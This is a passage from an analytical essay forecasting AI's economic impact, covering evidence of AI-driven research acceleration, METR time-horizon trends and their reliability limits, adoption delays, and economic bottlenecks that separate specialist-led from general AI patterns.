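Davidson had to guess how much AI would speed up AI research, but there is now some evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

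If AI accounts for more than half of the extra speed, progress without it would be less than 1.5 times the old rate, so AI has sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.3. This is consistent with the range Davidson expected once AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks. But it doesn't show that AI has reached that point, because he expected automation to be further along in AI research than in other work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the finding is.

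OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the company's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI thinks its overall progress probably won't speed up as much, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

METR's time horizons measure progress more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

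A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings (log₂(167/27)), or about 9.5 months at the current rate. At that rate, AI would succeed half the time at month-long tasks of this kind in September 2027, and at tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the date when they reach a working month by about 4.3 months either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder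 tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

Equal multiples of the time horizon don't always mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some earlier progress less impressive than it looked, but above 30 minutes the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular.

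Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show that the trend is hard to predict, even for someone who works at METR. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), up from 5 hours for the model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original guess, though it comes from a harder set of tasks.

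### Why a month-long horizon isn't a month-long job

An employee who failed at half of all assignments would not last long. To see how much reliability matters, suppose an AI system is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. If its horizon is *h* hours, it completes a task of *t* hours with probability 0.5^(*t*/*h*). With a horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, this gives:

| Success rate needed | Longest task now | Time until it can do a month-long task |
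|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 9.5 months |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 15 months |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 19 months |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 31 months |

Real systems don't fail this evenly, and they sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. Still, requiring 99% success instead of 50% delays the date by almost two years. When results are easy to check, a company may prefer to run the system several times and keep the attempt that works, in which case a 50% success rate is good enough.

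METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. This suggests a horizon of about three hours or less on real research, compared with 27 hours in METR's tests. One researcher's job can include both checking training runs, where the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks, and complex coding for the software that runs models, where they failed at 75%.

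*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger difference. Naam used a general index of AI capability to estimate the horizons of particular models at 80% success, and compared these estimates with the companies' own records. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

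Some of that difference may come from Naam's method. For the best model in September, it gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, whereas METR measured up to 27 hours in November at only 50%. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks people give agents at work may be impossible. But even a much smaller difference would make horizons from tests a poor guide to how much of a job AI can do.

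The difference is probably widest for work that depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on software because a program either passes its tests or fails them, but they have no such test for a good research direction. METR's comparison across domains found that a model can have a long time horizon in programming and a short one elsewhere, so extrapolating from software is a poor way to predict when AI could replace an office manager.

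### Adoption

People may take years to use what AI can already do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, rather than to a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes.

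Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and testing takes eight. If AI makes discovery a hundred times faster, the total falls from twelve years to just over eight. If reforms also halve testing time, it falls to about four. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to study ways to shorten such delays, such as testing drugs in computer simulations, rather than treat the delays as fixed.

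Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. If the gap persists, both limited capabilities and slow adoption are holding AI back, and some forecasts of its capabilities are too high.

Davidson also separates capability from use. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years, but guessed that going from actually doing 20% to doing more than 95% would take about ten, provided the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. New technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably. Workers who stand to lose their jobs will resist, and people will be reluctant to let AI make important decisions even if it seems safe.

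Organizations can put a general system to new uses with less delay than specialist systems. A hospital that wants specialist systems for ten tasks has to choose, buy, connect and approve ten products. With a general system, it can add a task by writing instructions and testing the results. The hospital still has to change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes, so some delay remains. But revenue from general AI has grown roughly a hundredfold since 2023, much faster than one would expect if every new use had to wait for a new product.

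Adoption delays can also make AI's effects more sudden. Suppose AI becomes able to do one task in 2026, but is so unreliable that companies take ten years to adopt it. In 2032, AI becomes able to do a second task, and by then it is good enough that companies need only four years. Companies therefore adopt AI for both tasks in 2036, even though it became able to do them six years apart. Davidson mentions an extreme version, in which a developer keeps its best models for its own research and starts selling them widely only once they are superhuman. Such models might also help their users overcome whatever had slowed adoption. An early-general pattern in what AI can do could then look like a late-general pattern in the economy.

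### Work that remains a bottleneck

Even if everyone adopted AI instantly, output would not grow in proportion to the number of tasks AI does. If AI writes software a thousand times faster but people still have to decide what to build, the speed of their decisions limits how much useful software gets made.

Economists use a number, *ρ*, to describe how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Davidson's model sets *ρ* to −0.5, which means that one can't easily replace the other. Suppose all tasks are equally important and AI does a share *a* of them so cheaply that they never limit output. If the number of people doing each remaining task stays the same, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *a*)² times its old level. If the people whose tasks AI took over move to the remaining ones and do them equally well, the limit is 1/(1 − *a*)³.

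| Share of tasks that AI does | Limit if people stay at their old tasks | Limit if displaced people move |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 8 times |
| 80% | 25 times | 125 times |
| 95% | 400 times | 8,000 times |

The highest figures are unrealistic because land, energy and raw materials would run short long before output rose that far. The lower figures are more informative. Even unlimited AI labour on a fifth of all tasks can't do much more than double output once. Most of the growth comes when AI takes over the last tasks, so output can rise late and steeply even if general systems overtake people and specialists at a steady rate.

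Bottlenecks affect AI research too. If researchers have to wait months for a training run or new chips, a million extra AI researchers may have little to do, and the feedback Davidson describes weakens. His model still tends to produce a sharp acceleration unless bottlenecks are severe or extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work.

The economist Pascual Restrepo argued in 2025 that bottlenecks need not last if computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. As computing power expands, computers take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but growth then depends on computing power, and workers' share of income falls towards zero.

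This argument is about the long run, so it is compatible with decades of delay. It also assumes AI that can do everything, and specialist systems might take a very long time to reach that point one task at a time. A capable general system could move on to each new bottleneck as it appeared. Bottlenecks therefore delay AI's effects most when specialists lead, because many tasks then go longest without a system that can do them.

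### Mistakes to avoid

The slow spread of specialist systems is a poor guide to how many fields will be changing at once when general systems improve. Between 2016 and 2023, an excellent translation service did nothing to automate programming, but improvements in a general model can affect both translation and programming. The spread of specialist systems is still a good guide to how long hospitals and courts take to change their procedures.

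When a general system beats specialist systems on a test, the economic effect may still be years away. Cost alone can delay it that long, as it has in translation.

Some forecasts count the same acceleration twice. The doubling time of 3.6 months already includes whatever help AI is giving to AI research. Someone who starts from that trend and adds all of Davidson's feedback assumes that AI's help will grow well beyond its present level, which may be right but needs a separate argument.

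Slow growth in output isn't strong evidence that AI is weak, because under the early-general pattern, bottlenecks and delays would keep output near its usual path for some time. A long gap between tests and everyday use also doesn't prove that the gap will last, so a forecaster has to check whether it is widening or narrowing.

### Telling the patterns apart

One sign of which pattern is occurring is how close together in time general systems overtake specialists in different fields. Under the specialist-led pattern, general systems would stop overtaking specialists, or specialists would regain the lead and keep it. Under the early-general pattern, general systems would continue to overtake specialists a few fields at a time. If general systems overtook specialists in weather, protein structure and driving within a year or two of one another, that would show that thresholds outside language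 and programming are close together, as the late-general pattern predicts.

Another sign is how companies automate new tasks. If they mostly commission a new system and collect new data for each task, automation is specialist-led. If they mostly write instructions for a model they already have, automation is not specialist-led, even if they later distil that model into a smaller one to save money.

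Measuring horizons on real work would help to distinguish the two general patterns. If the horizons that OpenAI and Google measure inside their own companies rise steadily along with METR's, users should see the benefits gradually. If the horizons inside companies stay at minutes while those on tests reach months, either the tests measure the wrong thing or a common weakness is holding general systems back on most real work. If there is such a weakness, removing it could make general systems useful for a great many jobs at once.

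Employment figures will probably take longer to become useful, but the differences between occupations are informative. A fall in hiring confined to translators or call centres would be consistent with either specialist or general systems. A moderate fall across many kinds of office work, with new hires affected first, would fit the early-general pattern better. Under the late-general pattern, hiring may not clearly change until shortly before the effects become very large, so normal employment figures are the least reassuring of these signs.
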